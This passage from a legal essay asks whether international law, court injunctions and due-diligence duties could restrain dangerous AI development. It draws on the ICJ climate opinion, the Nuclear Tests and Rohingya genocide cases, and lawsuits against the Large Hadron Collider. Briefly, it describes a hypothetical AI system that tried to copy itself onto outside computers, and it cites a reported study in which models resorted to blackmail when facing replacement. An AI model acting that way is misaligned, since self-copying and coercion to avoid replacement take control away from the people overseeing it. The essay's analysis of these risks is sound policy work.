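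The Court also said that a state that has suffered no harm may invoke responsibility for a breach (para. 442), because states owe the duty to prevent significant harm to the climate *erga omnes*, or to all other states (para. 440). *The 2025 International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion on Obligations of States* (Foster, 2025) reports that scholars see this as the first time the Court has accepted that such duties are owed to all states. But an uninjured state can make only the demands that Article 48 of the responsibility articles already allowed, and can't claim reparation for itself (para. 443).

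This would be the most useful part of the opinion for a country worried about somebody else's AI, because the country would not have to wait until it was a victim. However, the Court relied on all states' shared interest in things like the atmosphere and the high seas, and it has never said that they share a similar interest in AI safety. A system that could kill everyone would seem to concern every state at least as much as the atmosphere does.

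The Court offered little remedy for irreversible loss. It acknowledged that environmental damage is often hard to undo, and suggested that restitution could mean rebuilding infrastructure or restoring ecosystems (para. 451). If nobody can calculate the exact damage, a court may exceptionally award compensation as a lump sum, within the range the evidence supports (para. 454). Satisfaction might include educating the public about climate change (para. 455).

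If the damage from an uncontainable catastrophe kept growing, a court could still pick a reasonable lump sum and close the case. But plausible figures might range from billions to trillions of dollars, and the payment would not remove the AI system. In paragraph 456 of the climate opinion, the Court wrote that international law has an "important but ultimately limited role" in solving climate change, which it called an existential problem.

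### A careless licence and a quiet year

Suppose in January a government licenses a company to release an AI system that can break into computer networks. The company has told the regulator that the system tried to copy itself onto outside computers during the company's own tests. The regulator issues the licence anyway, without asking for an assessment. In March a neighbouring government finds out. By the following January nothing has gone wrong.

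The table lists what the neighbour could claim as of right during that year. The last column assumes the environmental rules extend to AI, which no court has decided.

| What the neighbour wants | If a breach requires the event | If carelessness is enough |
|---|---|---|
| An assessment of the system | Can ask, but has no breach to rely on | Can demand it, because the duty to assess continues |
| Suspension of the licence | Can ask | Can demand it as cessation |
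| Assurances about future licences | Can ask | Can demand them if the circumstances call for it |
| An acknowledgement of the breach | No, because there is no breach | Yes, if the neighbour counts as injured |
| Compensation | No | No, because it has lost nothing |
| Countermeasures, such as suspending a trade agreement | No | Yes, after a demand, if the neighbour counts as injured |

Even if a breach requires the event, a protest would be worthwhile because it would prevent the government from claiming ignorance later. The neighbour could also withdraw cooperation it had never promised, such as voluntary research. But it could not lawfully suspend a binding agreement in response to a breach that had not yet happened. In the worked example, the threat of suspended trade or research agreements was enough to make the government careful. If those agreements are binding, a threat to suspend them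 over carelessness is lawful only if carelessness is already a breach.

If it is, suspension of the licence would be the neighbour's most valuable demand. The government might resist by citing the road case, in which the International Court of Justice refused to order Costa Rica to stop. The neighbour could reply that the missing assessment had no continuing effect on Nicaragua, whereas the AI system is still running and nobody knows how dangerous it is. The neighbour would probably have less success seeking assurances about future licences. In that 2015 judgment, the Court presumed that a state would act in good faith once it had lost a case, and said it would order guarantees only "in special circumstances" (para. 141).

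The government could also answer much of the complaint by commissioning an assessment. States have considerable freedom to decide what an environmental impact assessment contains (para. 157), so an unwilling government might order a superficial one. But the evaluation has to be objective, and if the assessors confirmed the danger, the government would probably have to notify and consult its neighbours and would find it much harder to leave the licence in place.

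It is also uncertain which states count as injured. Nicaragua owned the river next to the road, but people anywhere could use or suffer from an AI system released online. The missing assessment might injure every country, or none until harm occurs. An uninjured state could still demand suspension and assurances if states owe the duty to all others. Its right to take countermeasures is disputed, and the 2001 articles deliberately left the question open.

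Suppose the system shuts down hospitals in the neighbouring country in the fourteenth month. The government would be in breach on either view, and the neighbour could finally claim compensation. But the neighbour would have to prove that a proper assessment would have kept the hospitals running.

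## Courts asked to act before the harm: nuclear tests, Myanmar and the Large Hadron Collider

A country whose hospitals might fail because of a foreign AI system would much rather stop the release than claim compensation later. The ICJ can sometimes help through provisional measures, which are binding interim orders that protect the parties' rights until the Court decides a case. Governments have sought them against nuclear tests and genocide. Private citizens have asked other courts for emergency orders against the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator that they thought might destroy the Earth.

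### What the applicant must show

The Court can make an interim order within weeks because it doesn't yet decide who is right. The applicant must show a *prima facie* basis for jurisdiction, meaning one that looks sufficient at first sight. It must also claim rights that are at least plausible and request measures that would protect them. There must be a risk of irreparable prejudice, which is damage that a later judgment couldn't put right. The matter must also be urgent, which a commentary from the American Society of International Law explains as "a real and imminent risk" of such damage before the final decision.

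Extinction would be the clearest possible case of irreparable prejudice, so an applicant worried about AI would have more trouble showing urgency. In 2006 Argentina asked the ICJ to stop Uruguay from building two pulp mills on a river the countries share. The judges refused by fourteen votes to one, partly because construction itself did not threaten the river and neither mill would start operating for about a year. The court might refuse, for similar reasons, to stop a company from building a data centre. A training run would be a better target if the applicant could show that the system might escape before its release.

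The slowness of international courts helps applicants who ask them to act before the harm, because the damage only has to be likely enough to occur before the final judgment, which may be years away.

A court can also order something less drastic than a halt. In 2001 Ireland asked the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea to stop Britain from opening a plant at Sellafield that would make nuclear fuel partly from plutonium. The Tribunal did not think the situation urgent enough to block the opening, but it ordered the two governments to consult and exchange information about the risks to the Irish Sea. An order to share the results of safety tests on an AI model would be much easier to obey than an order to stop training it.

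### French nuclear tests in the Pacific

France began testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere over French Polynesia in 1966. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had agreed three years earlier to stop atmospheric tests, but France and China had not joined them. On 9 May 1973, Australia and New Zealand each brought a case against France at the International Court of Justice. A week later, France wrote that the Court manifestly lacked jurisdiction. France refused to appoint an agent to represent it and asked the Court to remove the cases from its list (International Court of Justice, 1974).

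The International Court of Justice went ahead with the *Nuclear Tests Case (Australia v. France)* without France. On 22 June 1973, it decided by eight votes to six that France "should avoid nuclear tests causing the deposit of radio-active fall-out" on Australia. It made a parallel order in the *Nuclear Tests Case (New Zealand v. France)* on the same day by the same vote.

France maintained that too little fallout reached Australia to be dangerous. The Court did not find that the fallout had hurt anyone, but it said the scientific reports did not exclude the possibility that Australia might later prove irreparable damage. An applicant worried about AI could easily meet that standard, but the Court has since raised it, and a mere possibility would probably not be enough today.

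France exploded its next bomb on 21 July 1973, a month after the order, and carried out another series of tests in the summer of 1974. It could argue that it had broken no obligation, because lawyers disagreed about whether provisional measures were binding. The Court settled the question only in 2001, when it ruled that they were. In January 1974 France withdrew its general acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction, although this did not affect the pending cases.

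On 8 June 1974, the office of the new president, Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, announced that France would be able to test underground once that summer's series was over. He and his ministers repeated this publicly over the next few months. In December the Court held by nine votes to six that their statements legally bound France to stop atmospheric testing. The Court said there was nothing left to decide because Australia and New Zealand had obtained what they wanted, so it never ruled on whether the tests had been lawful.

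France kept its word and never tested in the atmosphere again. But between 1975 and 1991 it exploded well over a hundred devices under the same atolls. In June 1995, after a three-year pause, President Jacques Chirac announced a new series of tests. New Zealand tried to reopen its case, but the Court refused by twelve votes to three because the 1974 judgment concerned only atmospheric tests. France conducted six more tests and stopped for good in January 1996.

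A government could respond to a complaint about AI in much the same way, by forbidding a company to release a system to the public but letting the company keep using it internally. That would protect foreigners from the system's customers, as underground testing protected Australians from fallout, but it would not protect anyone if the system escaped.

### Why France went underground

France ignored the Court's order for two summers, so the order can't have been enough to change its policy. France also faced other pressure in 1973, when New Zealand sent a frigate carrying a cabinet minister to the test area, Australian trade unions boycotted French ships and goods, and Peru broke off diplomatic relations.

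The French announcement mentioned none of this and attributed the change to the stage the weapons programme had reached. Governments rarely admit to giving in, but there is good evidence that engineering progress influenced the decision. France had already tested underground in Algeria in the 1960s. Its first underground test in the Pacific took place less than nine months after its last atmospheric test, so engineers had almost certainly started preparing before the president's office announced the change.

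Technical readiness better explains when France could move its tests underground than why it wanted to, since drilling deep shafts into coral atolls was slower and more expensive than hanging a bomb from a balloon. The most likely motive was political pressure, including the lawsuit. China faced no lawsuit and much weaker protests in the Pacific, and it continued to test in the atmosphere until 1980. This is only weak evidence that pressure changed France's behavior, because China was also poorer and more isolated than France.

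The lawsuit did turn a policy that any later president could have reversed into a legal obligation, which neither protest nor engineering could have done. The obligation was narrow, and the Court inferred it from promises France had chosen to make.

### The Gambia's case against Myanmar

In August 2017 Myanmar's army began what it called clearance operations against the Rohingya, a mainly Muslim minority in the west of the country. More than 700,000 of the roughly 815,000 Rohingya living in northern Rakhine State fled to Bangladesh, according to *ICJ Finds Myanmar Responsible For Rohingya Genocide* (2026), a summary of the case by the law firm Aceris Law.

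The Gambia, a West African country, sued Myanmar at the ICJ in November 2019. Its justice minister had been a prosecutor at the UN tribunal for Rwanda, and CNN's *Myanmar genocide case can go ahead, top UN court rules* (2022) reports that stories he heard in a refugee camp in Bangladesh reminded him of the Rwandan genocide. Human Rights Watch's *World Court Finds Myanmar Committed Rohingya Genocide* (2026) describes the case as the first under the Genocide Convention brought by a country with no direct connection to the alleged crimes. Myanmar objected that The Gambia had no right to sue, but in 2022 the Court relied on the common-interest rule to let the case go ahead.

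On 23 January 2020, only 73 days after The Gambia filed the case, the International Court of Justice ordered provisional measures. The Gambia had asked for an order naming particular abuses, such as burning villages and destroying livestock (International Court of Justice, 2020), but the judges used the Genocide Convention's more general terms. Myanmar had to do everything in its power to prevent genocidal acts against the Rohingya, ensure that its army and any irregular armed units did not commit them, and preserve evidence. It also had to report on its compliance after four months and then every six months until the final decision, which JusticeInfo's *UN court's emergency measures in Rohingya case* calls one of the order's most unusual requirements.

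This was fast for an international court, but most of the harm had happened more than two years earlier. The order could protect only the Rohingya still in Myanmar.

### Whether Myanmar obeyed

Myanmar sent its reports, and the Court published all twelve in January 2026 with The Gambia's comments. But Myanmar did not preserve the evidence. In May 2020, less than four months after the order, the army burned large areas of Buthidaung township where Rohingya villages had stood. The judges found that the fires had destroyed the remains of at least five villages, and that in 2021 the state had finished building a base on the site of another. Myanmar had pointed to a 2020 presidential directive that forbade officials to destroy possible evidence, but the Court held by eleven votes to four that Myanmar had broken the order, according to the Thai news site The Thaiger's *แฉหลักฐาน! เมียนมาเผาทำลาย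 5 หมู่บ้านโรฮิงญา หลังศาลโลกสั่งห้ามทำลายหลักฐาน*, and the only remedy for that breach was a declaration.

The Court found too little evidence that Myanmar had broken the two measures meant to protect the Rohingya themselves, but this doesn't show that the order protected them. In 2022, as CNN reported, Rohingya groups and activists said there had been no meaningful attempt to end the persecution, and tens of thousands of people were still confined to camps. The army did not repeat the mass expulsion of 2017, but most of the people it might have expelled had already gone. The army also seized power in 2021 and was soon fighting a civil war, so nobody can say confidently what it would have done without the order.

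Other governments have a mixed record too. According to Völkerrechtsblog, states have failed to comply with the substance of provisional measures in around half of cases since 2001. But every state that the Court ordered to file reports has filed them. If the government in the worked example obeyed an order to delay its training run half the time, the order would on average cut the risk from 3% to 2.5%. If a catastrophe would cause $500 billion of damage abroad, the order would prevent $2.5 billion of expected damage at an expected cost of $1 billion. But the Court's cases include wars and genocide, and a government might be more or less willing to obey an order about AI.

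The destruction of the villages suggests that courts may not be able to preserve evidence about AI. Satellites photographed the burned land, and witnesses described what had happened. But if a company deleted the records of a dangerous experiment, satellite images would not show it.

### Where the case stands

On 19 November 2026, seven years after The Gambia brought the case, the International Court of Justice ruled by nine votes to six in *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026) that Myanmar had committed genocide. This was the first time the Court had found a state responsible for committing genocide, as opposed to failing to prevent it. The Court also found that Myanmar had failed to prevent genocide by people acting alongside its security forces and had failed to punish those responsible, as Mail & Guardian's *ICJ finds Myanmar committed genocide against Rohingya in historic ruling* (2026) reports.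 The judges rejected a separate claim that Myanmar had publicly incited private individuals to commit genocide.

The Court ordered Myanmar to investigate suspects, let displaced Rohingya return safely, and compensate victims for damage that it can't otherwise repair. The amount of compensation will be decided in a later phase of the case, according to *ICJ* by IIMM, the UN body that collects evidence of crimes in Myanmar. Myanmar has two years to report on what it has done and how much it should pay.

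Six days after the judgment, President Min Aung Hlaing, who commanded the army in 2017, rejected it. *Myanmar says it will not fully comply with ICJ genocide orders* (2026), published by bdnews24.com, quotes him as saying that the country would not comply with requirements "it considered inappropriate". He did not say which ones.

Parts of the judgment would still help a country worried about another country's AI. The judges confirmed that an uninjured state can seek reparation for the victims. As in *Corfu Channel*, they also drew inferences more readily about facts that only the accused state could know, partly because Myanmar had not cooperated. Aceris Law notes that they did not require Myanmar to prove its innocence. A government that refused to hand over an AI company's test results could face similar inferences at trial, though the trial might come too late.

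### Lawsuits against a particle accelerator

The Large Hadron Collider is a 27-kilometre ring of magnets under the border between France and Switzerland. CERN, the European organisation for nuclear research, uses it to smash protons together at very high energies. Before CERN switched it on in September 2008, a few critics claimed that the collisions might create a tiny black hole that would swallow the Earth. Others feared strangelets, hypothetical particles that might convert ordinary matter into more strangelets.

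CERN had a strong answer. Cosmic rays have been striking the Earth at comparable or higher energies for billions of years without destroying it. One objection was that a black hole made by a cosmic ray would fly through the Earth, whereas one made in the collider might be slow enough to stay. The physicists replied that much denser objects, such as white dwarfs and neutron stars, would have trapped even fast-moving black holes, and astronomers can see old stars of this kind that have survived.

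In August 2008 a group that included Otto Rössler, a German chemist, asked the European Court of Human Rights to make CERN's member states stop the Large Hadron Collider experiment. They relied mainly on the right to life. The Court grants interim measures only in exceptional cases, when an applicant shows an imminent risk of irreparable harm. It refused the request within days and published no reasons, so it is unclear which part of the test the applicants failed.

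In *Sancho v. Department of Energy*, Luis Sancho and Walter Wagner sued in Hawaii to stop American participation in the Large Hadron Collider until the government had studied the collider's environmental impact, as federal law requires for a "major federal action". In September 2008 the judge dismissed the case because the United States had paid less than a tenth of the construction cost and did not control the project. She acknowledged that the debate over the collider's risks concerned more than just physicists, but she did not try to resolve it.

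The appeals court upheld the result in 2010 and was more dismissive of the danger. To have standing in an American federal court, a claimant must show an actual or imminent injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. The judges held that Wagner's "speculative fear of future harm" was not such an injury. They added that the American government did not control CERN, so its failure to write a report could not be the cause of the Earth's destruction.

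The German Federal Constitutional Court examined more closely what a claimant must say about the science. A German woman living in Switzerland wanted her government to use its influence in CERN to stop the experiments. In February 2010 the court declined to hear her complaint because she had not coherently explained how the experiments could cause the disaster. The court said that general distrust of physics was not enough, and that she had to answer the arguments against her theory without relying on claims that contradicted well-established science. However great the feared damage, she still had to show that a connection between it and the experiments was at least hypothetically conceivable.

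This requirement is sensible because, if the size of the feared loss were enough on its own, anyone could stop any activity by claiming that it would end the world.

### A small chance of losing everything

Eric Johnson, an American law professor, nonetheless thought courts should have a better way to deal with such claims. In *The Black Hole Case* (2009), he asked how a judge should decide whether to halt the collider if the court had jurisdiction and the plaintiffs had standing.

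Judges often weigh the probability of harm against its size, but that method fails when everyone could die. A one-in-a-billion chance of killing all eight billion people on Earth is an expected loss of eight lives, which might be enough to stop an ordinary experiment. If the judge also counts everyone who might have lived in the future, almost any probability above zero is enough to stop the experiment. But if the judge ignores very small probabilities, the law offers no protection against an experiment that really is too dangerous.

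Johnson objected to the usual solution of asking experts for the probability, because almost everybody qualified to judge the collider had a stake in it. Particle physicists had waited years for its results, and many had careers that depended on those results. Four of the five people who wrote CERN's 2008 safety report worked at CERN. A court would normally be wary of witnesses with so much to lose, though this doesn't mean that they were dishonest or wrong.

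Johnson also described how the case for safety had changed. Physicists at first thought that no collider could make a black hole. When new theories implied that the Large Hadron Collider might make one, they argued that it would evaporate almost at once. They worked out the detailed argument from dense stars only after others questioned the evaporation. A judge who had accepted either earlier assurance would have relied on reasoning that the experts themselves later found insufficient.

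Johnson therefore proposed that judges examine the people and institutions behind a safety claim, because they can do that better than they can check the physics. A judge could ask whether the underlying theory is well tested, whether the researchers have made mistakes in their calculations, and whether there are signs that groupthink, money or ambition influenced the conclusion. Johnson did not argue that this inquiry would have led a court to stop the collider. His method could be unfair to a sound project, because nearly every large laboratory employs people who want it to succeed.

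Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg put part of the problem mathematically in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). If A means that the safety argument is sound and X is the disaster, then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that experts put the chance of disaster at one in a billion, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that their argument contains a serious mistake. Suppose also that if it does, the chance of disaster is one in ten thousand. The overall chance is then about one in ten million, a hundred times higher than the experts' figure. A judge can't avoid the second half of the formula by trusting the experts, because it covers the possibility that they are wrong.

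### What an applicant could show about AI

Someone who asked a court to stop an advanced AI system would have much better evidence than the collider's critics had. AI has no counterpart to the cosmic rays that have produced collisions like the collider's for billions of years without harm. The people building AI also take the danger seriously. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In a survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, published in 2024, the median respondent put the chance of extinction or a similarly severe outcome at 5% or more, depending on how the question was worded.

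Johnson's worry about experts with a stake partly reverses for AI, because some people who profit from the technology warn that it is dangerous. Courts usually give extra weight to a statement against the speaker's own interest, and a chief executive who says his product might kill everyone seems to be making one. Critics reply that such warnings also advertise the product's power. AI safety researchers have a stake in claims of danger too, because these attract funding to their field. But AI researchers with similar jobs and incentives disagree about the risk of extinction, whereas hardly any particle physicists thought the collider dangerous.

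A survey of opinions is still weak evidence of how a particular system would cause a catastrophe. The German judges would have wanted an account of the mechanism and a reply to the counterarguments. An applicant could offer some of this. In 2025, for example, Anthropic reported that models from several developers had resorted to blackmail in simulated offices when they faced replacement. The scenarios were artificial and the harm was far less serious than extinction, but theories of how humans could lose control of AI predict this kind of behaviour. The real intrusions by AI agents in 2026 would be better evidence, at least of survivable harm. An applicant could probably meet the German requirement of a coherent account, which is much easier than proving that catastrophe is likely.

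An American court might require a higher probability of harm than the ICJ does. In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council*, a 2008 case about naval sonar and whales, the Supreme Court held that anyone seeking a preliminary injunction must show that irreparable harm is likely, not just possible. Read literally, that test would require a judge to refuse to stop a training run with a 3% chance of killing everyone. The ICJ's requirement of a real and imminent risk leaves more room for harm that is improbable but disastrous.

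Deciding what to stop would still be hard. CERN had one machine and a date for switching it on, whereas several AI companies train models more or less continuously, and an outsider may not know which run is dangerous. The applicant would need the company's own test results, which are often secret, and could realistically start by requesting an order to preserve and disclose them.

### Finding a court with jurisdiction

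This evidence matters only if a court can hear the case. The Gambia could sue Myanmar because both had accepted Article IX of the Genocide Convention, which sends disputes to the ICJ. The United States and China joined the Convention with reservations, so neither can be sued under Article IX without its consent. An AI catastrophe would rarely be genocide anyway, because genocide requires intent to destroy a particular group.

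No comparable treaty on AI gives the Court jurisdiction over either country, and neither accepts its jurisdiction generally. The United States used to, but it withdrew in 1985 after Nicaragua sued it for supporting rebels and mining harbours. France had likewise withdrawn in 1974 after being sued. The European Court of Human Rights can't order either country to do anything, since neither belongs to the Council of Europe.

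Britain is a more promising target. It accepts the ICJ's general jurisdiction, with some exceptions, and Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. But since 2017 Britain has required a state to give it six months' written notice before bringing a claim on that basis, and a training run could be over by then.

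## Reading a duty to prevent AI catastrophe into existing law

No treaty expressly requires governments to prevent an AI catastrophe. The closest is a convention on AI and human rights that the Council of Europe adopted in May 2024, which does not deal specifically with extinction. Some lawyers think older rules on the environment, human rights and war already impose this duty. If they are right, a government that lets a reckless company go ahead is breaking the law today, even if no court can hear the case. But a government can easily deny a duty that lawyers have pieced together from rules about other things, and it may ignore even a duty it accepts.

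### Precaution and the right to life

In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the law professors Druzin, Boute and Ramsden make the most direct case for reading this duty into existing law. They start from the precautionary principle, which governments developed for environmental dangers that scientists did not yet fully understand. During climate negotiations in 1991, Vanuatu's ambassador warned against waiting for proof of such dangers: "The proof, we fear, will kill us." Under the best-known version of the principle, in the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments may not use scientific uncertainty as a reason to delay cost-effective precautions against serious or irreversible damage.

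Druzin and colleagues argue that the precautionary principle has spread from the environment to public health, chemicals and biotechnology, and is therefore now a general principle of international law that also covers AI. They also argue that it requires governments to act, rather than merely allowing them to. Their best authority is a 2011 opinion on deep-sea mining from the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea. Under that opinion, a government that sponsors a mining company must take precautions once there are "plausible indications of potential risks", and it fails in due diligence if it ignores them.

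They also draw on the right to life. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the main treaty on civil and political rights, says that states must respond with due diligence to "reasonably foreseeable threats" to life. The European Court of Human Rights has required governments to regulate the licensing, operation and supervision of dangerous activities. Human rights law does not bind companies directly, but it obliges states to control them. From all this, the authors conclude that governments must regulate the development of AI, but they leave open what the regulations should contain.

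The Committee also says that a state can violate the right to life even if nobody dies. This avoids the timing problem in *Bosnia v. Serbia*, because a government that ignored a foreseeable threat from an AI system would be in breach before the system harmed anyone.

Another advantage of human rights law is that individuals can often complain without waiting for a government to do it for them. But this works worst in the two countries that matter most, China and the United States. China signed the civil and political rights treaty in 1998 but has never ratified it. The United States has ratified it but does not let individuals complain to the Committee, and has long maintained that the treaty doesn't protect people outside American territory.

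### Where the argument is weakest

The weakest step is the claim that the precautionary principle applies to AI under general international law. Druzin and colleagues cite much of the contrary evidence in their footnotes. In 1998 the World Trade Organization's (WTO) appeal judges said that, at least outside environmental law, the principle still awaited "authoritative formulation". In 2006 a WTO panel noted that no international court had authoritatively recognised it as general law even for the environment. The Human Rights Committee endorses precaution, but in a passage about environmental damage and climate change.

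The argument might be stronger if it dropped precaution and relied on foreseeability alone. After the heads of the leading AI companies signed a public statement about the risk of extinction from AI in 2023, a government could hardly claim that nobody had warned it. But the human rights cases support this argument less than they first appear to. Two of the European cases concerned a rubbish tip in Istanbul, where a methane explosion killed 39 people in 1993, and a reservoir near Vladivostok, which flooded people's homes in 2001. Both were familiar kinds of hazard, and the Court ruled after the harm had happened. In *Daniel Billy v. Australia* (2022), the Human Rights Committee considered the threat that sea levels would pose to low-lying islands in 10 to 15 years. It found that Australia had violated other rights of the islanders, but not their right to life. A complaint that an unfinished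 AI system might cause extinction would be harder to win.

The law professor John McGinnis argues against precaution on the grounds that the benefits of AI are certain, whereas experts disagree about whether it could destroy humanity. Other critics draw on Cass Sunstein's argument that a strong precautionary principle is paralysing because acting and not acting both carry risks. Druzin and colleagues point out that Sunstein makes an exception for catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate, for which he favours a large margin of safety.

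But he does not say how large, and neither does the Rio Declaration. A cost-effective measure is the cheapest way of reaching a goal. In the worked example, the government should therefore choose a $200 million test over a $2 billion delay if both cut the risk equally. Cost-effectiveness doesn't determine whether the government must cut a 3% risk to 2% at all.

Some lawyers take the milder view that precaution justifies regulation without requiring it. This view would not push a reluctant government to act, but it would help a willing one defend its decision. If a company's foreign shareholders claimed compensation because the government had halted a training run, the government could reply that it had relied on respected scientists, even if they were in the minority. Trade judges have accepted this kind of argument in disputes about health.

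Druzin and colleagues argue that people who design an AI system despite a grave risk should bear heightened responsibility for what it does. They concede that this "may appear moot" if a superintelligent system ended humanity. They answer that attacks short of extinction would oblige the state to investigate and prosecute the people responsible, and that the prospect of prosecution would make developers more careful.

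This is a reasonable answer for survivable catastrophes, since an executive may fear prison more than a fine that the company pays. For extinction, it has the same weakness as Weil's plan to charge companies for near misses, because a dangerous system might do no smaller harm first. But the paper concedes only that punishment afterwards would be pointless. Its main claim, that governments must regulate beforehand, doesn't depend on anyone surviving to punish.

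### A patchwork of duties

Coco and Dias (2024), in *'Handle with Care'*, treat due diligence as a standard that appears in many separate rules, which together form a "patchwork". It includes the *Corfu Channel* duty not to let one's territory be used against other states, the duty to prevent significant cross-border harm, human rights law and the law of war. They wrote the chapter in 2021 for a handbook on warfare, so most of their examples involve weapons, surveillance and disinformation rather than extinction.

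Their hardest problem is that a government breaches the *Corfu Channel* duty only if it knew or should have known of the danger, and even an AI system's developers often can't predict what it will do. Coco and Dias answer that this unpredictability is itself well known. AI systems are liable to fail in situations that their training data didn't cover, so a government that permits their use in such situations should expect failures. For example, a company might use facial recognition software on ethnic groups abroad that it wasn't trained to recognise.

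This approach works for facial recognition because a regulator can check which faces were in the data, but it works much less well for catastrophe. If knowing that AI is unpredictable were enough to trigger the duty, every government would be on notice about every AI system, and the duty would not help a regulator tell a dangerous training run from a harmless one.

Dias later applied the argument to AI agents, which carry out tasks online with little supervision, in a September 2025 policy brief for the Partnership on AI, a non-profit organisation. *Governing AI Agents Globally*, a Just Security article presenting that work, is more cautious. It says that international law "arguably" requires states to take care when they allow companies to develop and deploy agents. It also acknowledges that states usually answer for foreseeable harm, and that an agent's actions may not be foreseeable. On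 this account, the unpredictability that the 2021 chapter treated as a reason to hold governments responsible may instead excuse them.

On Coco and Dias's reading, the two broadest duties in the patchwork would also give other states no breach to complain of before an extinction-level catastrophe. They accept that a state breaches the *Corfu Channel* duty only when somebody violates another state's rights, and they think a state breaches the duty on cross-border harm only after the harm has happened and it has failed to compensate the victim. The ICJ's 2025 climate opinion, which came out after the chapter, supports a more useful reading.

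One of the narrower duties avoids this problem. A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires its members to review the legality of any new weapon they develop or buy, and a state breaks that rule simply by skipping the review. The official commentary warns states not to adopt weapons merely because they fear that others will. But a commercial AI model that writes software is not usually a weapon. The United States also never ratified the protocol, although it reviews its own weapons as a matter of policy.

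### The quarrel over cyberspace

AI agents can do much of their damage through computer networks, and governments disagree about whether due diligence is a binding obligation there. In 2015 a UN group of government experts agreed that states should not knowingly allow wrongful cyber operations from their territory, but only as a voluntary norm. Coco and Dias cite Finland, France and the Netherlands as treating due diligence as an obligation. The African Union and the European Union took a similar position in 2024.

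The United States said in 2021 that it had not found enough state practice, or enough evidence that states felt legally bound, to support a general obligation of due diligence. Britain, Israel and New Zealand have also questioned whether one exists in cyberspace.

Defenders reply that general rules apply to new technology without states having to adopt them again. Logically, they have the stronger argument. Albania's duty to warn ships in 1946 didn't depend on a special custom about mines, and the ICJ held in 1996 that the law of war covers nuclear weapons, even though much of that law is older than they are. But customary law depends on what states accept. As long as the American government rejects the general duty, its lawyers can tell it in good faith that it has no legal obligation to restrain an AI company for the benefit of foreigners.

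### Too vague for a regulator

Due diligence is a much less definite standard for a regulator to apply than the limit the Trail arbitrators set on how many tons of sulphur a smelter could release in an hour. Coco and Dias suggest many sensible measures, including impact assessments throughout a system's life, independent audits, automatic shut-off mechanisms and properly trained supervisors. But one government could order six months of outside testing and another could accept a short report from the company, and both would say they had complied.

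In *Weapons of Mass Disruption*, the Singapore-based law professor Simon Chesterman (2021) argues that existing law requires little more of a state without a treaty obligation than to use due diligence to prevent cross-border harm and to notify other states if it occurs. He adds that notification may not be enough to avert a catastrophic risk. If an AI system had seized control of weapons, for example, notifying neighbouring states would do little to protect them.

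Regulators could make the duty more definite by focusing on the companies that rent out computing power. *From Compute to Coercion*, a conference abstract, proposes that governments require these companies to identify their customers, keep records, report certain high-risk activity and sometimes cut off access. An inspector could check whether a company had done those things. However, the proposal deals with election interference and cyber operations, and does not claim to settle when due diligence applies. A company could tell the government that a customer had started an enormous training run, but not whether the resulting system would be safe.

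### How a duty could work without a threat

A government may obey a rule even when it doesn't fear punishment, because its own lawyers may object before it acts. Abram Chayes, the State Department's legal adviser during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, later argued that law helped shape the American response, a naval "quarantine" approved by other states in the Americas. But Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state who advised President Kennedy during the crisis, told international lawyers in 1963 that "the survival of states is not a matter of law."

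Leaders often override legal advice when they think the stakes are high enough. In 2003 the British Foreign Office's lawyers believed that invading Iraq without another Security Council resolution would be unlawful. The government relied instead on the attorney general, who told Parliament that the invasion was legal. Ministers who thought an AI training run was vital to national security could probably find a lawyer to approve it too, especially while the duty to prevent AI catastrophe remains so vague.

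National courts can do more, because a government generally obeys its own judges. In 2019 the Dutch Supreme Court, relying partly on the right to life, ordered the Netherlands to cut greenhouse gas emissions to at least 25% below their 1990 level by the end of 2020. The government closed a coal-fired power station early and narrowly met the target, partly because the pandemic reduced emissions. This case supports Druzin and colleagues' argument better than most of the cases they cite, because the judges enforced a human rights duty before the worst of the harm occurred.

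The Dutch judges, however, could take their 25% from a broad scientific consensus, and no similar figure exists for AI. American judges would also find it hard to follow the Dutch example, because the United States ratified the civil and political rights treaty on the understanding that courts could not apply it unless Congress first passed a law.

A duty also gives other governments a common standard. If France complains about an American training run without pointing to a rule, Washington can dismiss the complaint as envy. Once both governments have accepted the same rule, they can argue about whether the company's tests were good enough. Whether such criticism changes what governments do is an empirical question. Global Partners Digital (2026), a digital rights group, wants governments to treat "red lines" for AI as part of their human rights obligations, but it also asks them to help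 define those red lines, so the standard is not ready to use yet.

Finally, a rule can reassure a government that its rivals will be careful too. In the worked example, if the foreign competitor has to wait as well, the loss needed to justify the delay falls from $1 trillion back to $200 billion.

A duty to prevent AI catastrophe works only if each side can see what the other is doing. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned germ weapons but set up no inspections. The Soviet Union joined it and then secretly built the largest germ weapons programme in history. Ken Alibek, a senior scientist in the programme who later moved to the United States, said he had believed the Americans were cheating too.

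### Do states comply because the rules are easy?

Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes gave the best-known account of compliance without punishment in *The New Sovereignty* (1995). They thought states generally intend to keep the treaties they sign. When states fail, it is usually because the treaty is ambiguous, they lack money or expertise, or changing an economy takes time. Sanctions don't fix any of these problems, and governments rarely impose them. The Chayeses recommended clear reporting, technical help, ways of settling disputes and persistent discussion with the state that has fallen behind.

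In their reply, *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996), George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom did not dispute that most states comply with most treaties. They argued that many treaties require little more than states would have done anyway, so high compliance is no evidence that a demanding treaty would work without punishment. The more a treaty requires, the more a state can gain by cheating, and the stronger the enforcement has to be.

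Both accounts can explain the treaty that protects the ozone layer. In 1995 Russia admitted that it would miss the deadline for ending production of the banned chemicals. Other members limited its exports of them, international lenders helped pay to close the factories, and production stopped at the end of 2000. Russia missed the deadline more from lack of money than from bad faith, as the Chayeses would expect. But the treaty also restricts trade with non-members, so states had a material reason to join.

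For AI, the objection from Downs and his colleagues is the more serious one. If a treaty required companies to publish safety reports that they already publish, compliance would be nearly perfect and nothing would change. Governments might also accept the $200 million test without much enforcement. But requiring a leading company to halt for six months would tempt a state to cheat.

### What still works when the risk is extinction

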